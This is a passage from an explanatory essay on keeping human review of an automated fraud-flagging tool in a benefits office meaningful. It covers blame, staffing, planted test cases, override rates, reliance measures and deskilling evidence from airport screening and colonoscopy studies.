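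M could plausibly become that large. When a missed fraud comes to light, the file shows that the officer overrode the tool's warning. A wrongly accused claimant may never appeal, and if they do, the officer can point to the tool. An office may have decided that a missed fraud is only twice as bad as a wrongly stopped payment, but if its appraisals penalise the missed fraud ten times as severely, its officers will follow the appraisals. Officers who expect to be penalised for overriding the tool are unlikely to do so, even with written permission.

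### The person who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame for a system they could hardly influence, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts concentrated on the mistakes of the operators and the pilots.

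Drivers can also be blamed for crashes they had little chance of preventing. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's autopilot in Florida. Ten seconds later, the car drove under a truck that had turned onto the road, killing him. Tesla says that the driver is always responsible. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), Professor David Abbink objects that drivers in such accidents often have no realistic chance to intervene. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the user. To prevent this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues demand that responsibility match ability and authority.

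The same interview describes simulation studies in which people judged who was responsible when a car was partly driving itself. Even those who knew it was unreasonable to hold the driver responsible still did so. If people judge office decisions the same way, they will blame the officer whose name is on a stopped payment, regardless of who is formally responsible. The office has to correct for this by recording who chose the threshold, the number of staff and the information on the screen.

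A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. If a newspaper reports that a careless officer took the hospital patient's money, the story seems complete, and nobody asks why the officer had only 12 minutes. But the idea can also excuse too much. An officer who had 40 minutes, a full file and a telephone, and still signed without looking, is at fault. Whether an officer is a scapegoat or at fault depends on what the office gave them, which is a good reason to record those conditions before anyone has a motive to misremember them.

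### What to write down before launch

The hypothetical office could settle this in a document of about a page, signed by the manager responsible for it. The office should get its figures by timing officers on old claims, since a supplier's estimate is likely to leave out the telephone call.

| Decision | The invented office's answer |
|---|---|
| **Staffing** | |
| How long does a proper check take? | 40 minutes, including a call to the claimant |
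| How many flags can one officer handle? | 195 a month |
| What happens when there are more? | The tool flags fewer claims and payments continue; nobody shortens the check |
| What happens to time that the tool saves? | It goes to calls and appeals before the office cuts any posts |
| **Information** | |
| What does the officer see? | The reasons for the flag, the letters, the date of every record, and the fact that one flag in four is right |
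| What does the tool not check? | A list agreed with the supplier, which includes hospital stays and outdated records |
| Where does a correction go? | Into the record that the tool reads, on the same day |
| **Authority** | |
| Who may refuse to stop a payment? | Any officer, alone |
| Which choice needs more justification? | Stopping, with evidence other than the score |
| Who may change or switch off the tool? | A named manager, who replies to officers' reports within five working days |
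| Who answers for mistakes caused by lack of time? | The manager who set the threshold and the number of staff |

The overflow rule is the hardest to keep. When flags rise to 900 in a bad month, the time one officer has for each flag falls from 12 minutes to under nine, and the officer is under pressure to sign faster. If the tool can't exceed the limit without the named manager's written consent, someone who can hire more staff has to notice the problem.

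## Testing whether the control is real

An office can put every answer in that table into practice and still lose control later, because the officers get used to the screen or the supplier changes the tool. It therefore has to test the arrangement before launch and keep testing it afterwards. Tracking, tracing and the reviewer's judgement need separate tests, since an office can pass one and fail the others.

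### Change one fact

To test whether decisions track the relevant facts, the example office can take an old claim with a late form and make two versions of it, identical except that one contains a letter showing the claimant was in hospital. A tester runs both versions through the tool and gives each to a different officer, because an officer who saw both would notice the difference. The tester then compares the scores and the decisions.

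If the score stays the same but the decision changes, the officer is doing the tracking, which is enough. If the score changes but the decision doesn't, the officers are probably basing their decisions on something else. If neither changes, the office fails its hospital patients, even if it does well elsewhere.

One pair proves little, because some officers are stricter than others. Suppose the office makes 40 pairs and assigns the versions to officers at random, and payments continue in 36 of the 40 files with the letter and 34 of the 40 without it. Most hospital patients keep their money, but the letter hardly affects the decisions. The officers are lenient with everyone, and stricter officers might stop the same patients' payments next year.

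The tester should also vary whether the letter is in the claim file, in another department's records, or held only by a colleague who plays the claimant on the telephone. An office that passes when the letter is in the file but fails when it is in the other department's records has the same problem as the staff who chose the targets at Minab. If an office fails only the telephone version, its officers aren't calling claimants.

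Changing some facts, such as the claimant's name or nationality, should not change the decision. The Dutch tax administration's model would have failed that test. To check that decisions follow the lawmakers' reasons, the tester can keep the claim the same and change the rule, for example by giving officers a file dated the day after a longer deadline for ill people takes effect.

These tests cover only the facts that somebody thought of varying. The best source of new ones is the appeals that claimants win.

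### Name the person behind a past decision

To test tracing, an auditor from outside the team draws 30 stopped payments at random every quarter. For each one, the auditor tries to name a person who understood the system and could have acted otherwise.

The officer who signed is the obvious candidate. Without saying whether the claimant appealed, the auditor asks the officer how many of every four flags are right, what the tool doesn't check, and how they would have kept the payment running. The auditor then checks the records to see whether the officer had time for a proper check and whether refusals take effect. If the officer thinks most flags are right, the auditor turns to the manager who set the threshold. If nobody qualifies, the office has found a responsibility gap, even though the log contains a name.

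As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 30 decisions with no failures, up to about 10% of all stopped payments might still have been stopped without a person actually making the decision. The auditor would need 300 decisions with no failures to lower that limit to 1%.

Calvert describes a model from research on automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert control. An office can use such scores to compare its arrangements from year to year, but it shouldn't average them across people. If a supplier has full knowledge but no power and an officer has full power but no knowledge, their average score could look good even though nobody meets the condition.

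The auditor needs a different question for a manager who controls the tool in advance by setting limits on it. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that control is meaningful only if the system's behaviour is predictable enough. The auditor can therefore show the manager 20 new claims and, before anyone runs the tool, ask which ones it will flag.

### What an override rate hides

Managers usually have the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject, because it can be calculated from any log. In the invented office, an override means that an officer clears a flagged claim. The rate depends on the share of flags that are wrong (s), the share of wrong flags that officers clear (W), and the share of right flags that they clear (R).

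override rate = s × W + (1 − s) × R

Only the difference between W and R shows whether the officers can tell honest claimants from fraudulent ones.

| Invented example | Wrong flags cleared (W) | Right flags cleared (R) | Difference | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who judge the files, three flags in four wrong | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 33% |
| Officers who clear files regardless, three flags in four wrong | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
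| Officers who judge the files, one flag in ten wrong | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 13% |

The officers in the second row add nothing, even though they look the most independent. A lottery that cleared 40% of the files would do as well. The officers in the third row have the same judgement as those in the first, but their override rate is lower because the supplier improved the tool. A manager who saw the rate fall from 33% to 13% might accuse them of rubber-stamping.

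The office needs W and R separately as well as the difference between them, because it has already decided that one mistake is worse than the other. Officers who clear 95% of wrong flags and 65% of right ones also have a difference of 30 points. They would stop payments to only about 25 honest people a month, but release 104 of the 160 fraudulent claims the tool had caught.

### Planting cases with known answers

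The office can't calculate W and R from its ordinary work because it doesn't know which flags are wrong. Successful appeals reveal some of them, but an honest claimant who never appeals looks the same in the records as a fraudulent one. The office can solve this by planting cases whose answers it already knows.

The office makes test files from old, fully investigated claims by changing the names and dates. Some have correct flags and some have wrong ones. To test for omission errors, the office also puts a few fraudulent claims without flags among the random claims that officers read. A colleague answers the telephone as the claimant so that the test covers more than reading files. Officers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones.

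Suppose officers clear 20 of 50 planted wrong flags, or 40%. The uncertainty in a share p from n cases is

± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives about 14 points either way, so the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The office could be protecting a quarter of wrongly flagged people or more than half. Turning the formula round shows how many cases it would take to know the rate to within 5 points:

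n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 370

Reviewing 370 planted errors at 40 minutes each would take about 247 hours, nearly half of the 520 hours that four officers have in a month. Reviewing 50 wrong and 50 right planted flags a month would take 67 hours, which fits within the 87 hours left after real claims. At that rate, the office would reach 370 errors in seven or eight months.

The office can find out much sooner whether its officers are exercising any judgement, which is the more urgent question. If the officers also clear 5 of the 50 right flags, the difference between the two clearance rates is 30 points, with an interval from about 14 to 46. So 100 planted cases are enough to show that the officers are exercising some judgement, though not how much. With only ten cases of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from about −6 to 66, and the office couldn't rule out that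 its officers were guessing.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If one of the four officers catches nearly every error and the others catch few, the result describes this team but is a poor predictor of how many errors the next person the office hires will catch.

### What airports learned from fictitious bombs

Airports have planted known cases for more than 20 years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for between 1% and 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictitious. The share of planted items that a screener finds is the hit rate. At many airports, under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta,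 Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

In the largest check of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, but only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance.

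A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression. If the result has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 images and reaching 0.9 roughly 390. An officer in the invented office who gets 25 planted cases a month would need four months to reach even 100, so no manager should discipline anybody over one month's figures.

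Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence for this link was weaker, with a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

But a planted item can be too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put them. The average hit rate of 88% at that airport therefore probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would find. In the invented office, a planted claimant who always answers the telephone at the first ring would also make the test too easy. The office should ask officers afterwards which files they took for tests.

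A larger problem with copying the airport system is that adding threats to real bags measures only whether screeners find them, so a screener who raised the alarm on every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Buser and colleagues point out that systems that show stored images of complete bags can also measure false alarms, by including harmless bags. The invented office needs to measure both. The airport screeners also had no software telling them that a bag was safe, so their results support planting cases but don't show how often people resist a wrong recommendation.

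### Planted cases change the people they measure

People tend to miss things that rarely occur. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage task, people missed four times as large a share of the targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people are more ready to answer that nothing is there, so they also raise fewer false alarms. When software is very accurate, its mistakes are the rare targets that a reviewer has to find. Planting mistakes makes them more common, so the reviewer may be better at finding them during the test than on an ordinary day.

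Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each one. If the office plants only hospital stays, its officers may get better only at noticing hospital stays.

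Other evidence makes the benefit less certain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets. The only one that worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that feedback on each case did not solve the problem among people checking identity documents, a task closer to an officer's work than finding a letter T.

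The number of cases to plant therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. Most flags in the invented office are already wrong, so another 50 wrong and 50 right ones hardly change what officers expect. A hospital whose software errs once in 50 cases should plant few errors if it wants to know how its doctors normally perform, so the result will take a long time. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a queue of 650 files a month would contain about 19 planted cases, and collecting 370 errors would take more than a year and a half.

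People may perform better when they know they are being watched. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more targets when a camera was recording them, and the screeners at the airport in Buser's study knew that the system was monitoring them. Officers probably perform better than usual during a week-long audit. Planting test cases all year avoids this problem because it tests officers under their ordinary working conditions.

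### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have their own measures of whether people follow a system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The most influential recent ones come from Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed looking only at cases where the person and the system first disagree and one of them is right. The person records a judgement, sees the advice and decides again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two resulting ratios, which in plain words are:

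- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In the invented group of 150 claims with very high scores, 90 are fraudulent. Suppose the tool recommends stopping all 150 payments, and officers judge each claim before they see that recommendation.

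| First judgement | Final decision | Honest claimants | Fraudulent claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | 30 | 8 |
| Continue | Stop | 10 | 12 |
| Stop | Stop | 20 | 70 |

Relative self-reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. These are more informative than the officers' rate of agreement with the tool, which is 75% (112 of 150) but doesn't show who was right. They also separate two weaknesses that need different remedies, officers giving in to wrong advice (low self-reliance) and officers ignoring correct advice (low AI reliance).

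However, neither ratio includes the 20 honest claimants in the last row, whom officer and tool both misjudged. Half of the 60 honest claimants lose their money, although the officers stood by a correct first judgement three times out of four. For a claimant, a wrong decision is the same whether or not the officer changed their mind. The office should therefore use the two ratios to measure how the advice affects its officers, and W and R to measure what happens to claimants.

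Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed method. About half used the two ratios. Others counted how often people accepted wrong advice, including when they had made the same mistake themselves. Trust questionnaires can't replace these measures, since people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

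The evidence behind the measures is also narrow. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were lay people, and in seven the AI was simulated. Most studies measured reliance at fixed points, so little is known about how it develops over months of work. The ratios also require a first judgement, which most offices never record. Adding that step changes how officers behave, as the experiments on cognitive forcing showed, so an office can't use the ratios to find out how its officers behaved without it.

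### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

An office that passes every test in its first month may fail a year later. Officers learn to recognise planted files, so the office has to keep replacing them. At the airport Buser studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the images every year. A more serious worry is that officers will lose their skills, as Bainbridge described in factories, and nobody will be able to tell when the system is wrong.

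The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

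Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

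On days with the software the rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on days without it but no higher than before the doctors started using it. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using the software makes doctors worse when they work without it, randomised trials that compare examinations with and without it overstate its benefit.

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall. Doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with the software, against 795 in the first, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that doctors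 with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI software in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

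| Norwegian trial | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

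The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the danger is greatest when people usually have the tool but must sometimes work without it, which is the arrangement most offices would choose.

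An office should measure its officers' unaided judgement before launch, because nobody can reconstruct it later. The officers can decide a set of old claims with known answers, without seeing any score, and repeat this every year with a different set. Small losses of skill will still escape notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of honest claimants that officers clear, the office would need about 290 honest claims each time, or more than 190 hours of work.

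### After an update

A supplier can invalidate all these results overnight by changing the model. Suppose the officers have learned that the tool makes mistakes on late forms with new bank accounts. The supplier fixes that fault, but the new version wrongly flags people whose rent has gone up. The tool may be more accurate overall, but the officers now distrust it where it has improved and have no experience of its new mistakes.

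After each update, the office should therefore rerun the pairs of claims that differ by one fact, plant new errors typical of the new version, and tell the officers what has changed. If the supplier updates the tool every quarter, the office will never collect 370 planted errors for any one version. It will have to use the smaller test of 50 wrong and 50 right flags, which can at least detect that officers have stopped telling wrong flags from right ones. The contract should give the office the right to keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

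### When control has lapsed

Most signs of lapsed control appear in records that an office already keeps, provided somebody looks at them.

| Sign in the invented office | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Officers clear wrong and right planted flags at about the same rate | Let no stop take effect until a second officer has checked the file without seeing the score |
| The typical check falls from 40 minutes to 15, or calls to claimants halve | Flag fewer claims until every check includes a call again |
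| Claimants win appeals on facts that were already in the file | Find out whether the screen hid the fact or the officer skipped it |
| Written reasons repeat the same phrase | Have a colleague reopen a random sample of those files |
| Officers can't say how many flags in four are right | Stop them signing until they can |
| Nobody can decide claims on a day when the tool fails | Schedule regular days without it |

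Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, checks may be shorter because new software gathers the letters, so results on the planted cases should determine whether the shorter checks are still good enough.

Before launch, the office should decide which result will make it withdraw the tool, because afterwards managers will have savings to defend. The hard case is an inconclusive result, such as an interval from −6 to 66 points. Since claimants bear the harm, the office should treat an inconclusive result as a failure for any decision that stops a payment, and let payments continue while it plants more test cases.

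The office should work out in advance what it would lose by switching the tool off. Without the tool to choose files, the officers would find about 13 frauds a month instead of 144. The office could use a simple published rule to choose files while the tool is off, but it can switch the tool off only if its officers still know how to work without it.

If review adds nothing and the office still wants to keep the tool, it should admit that the decision is automated. In the EU or Britain, the legal safeguards for automated decisions then apply. The office should also remove the officer's name from the letter and take responsibility for the result itself. Automation is sometimes defensible. The invented office already pays nearly all unflagged claims without anyone reading them, and it could say so publicly.

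The office would find it much harder to make the same admission about stopped payments, because it would have to ask lawmakers to authorise a system that takes money from 490 honest people every month to catch 160 frauds. If it can't justify that in public, it shouldn't do the same thing with an officer's signature on each letter.
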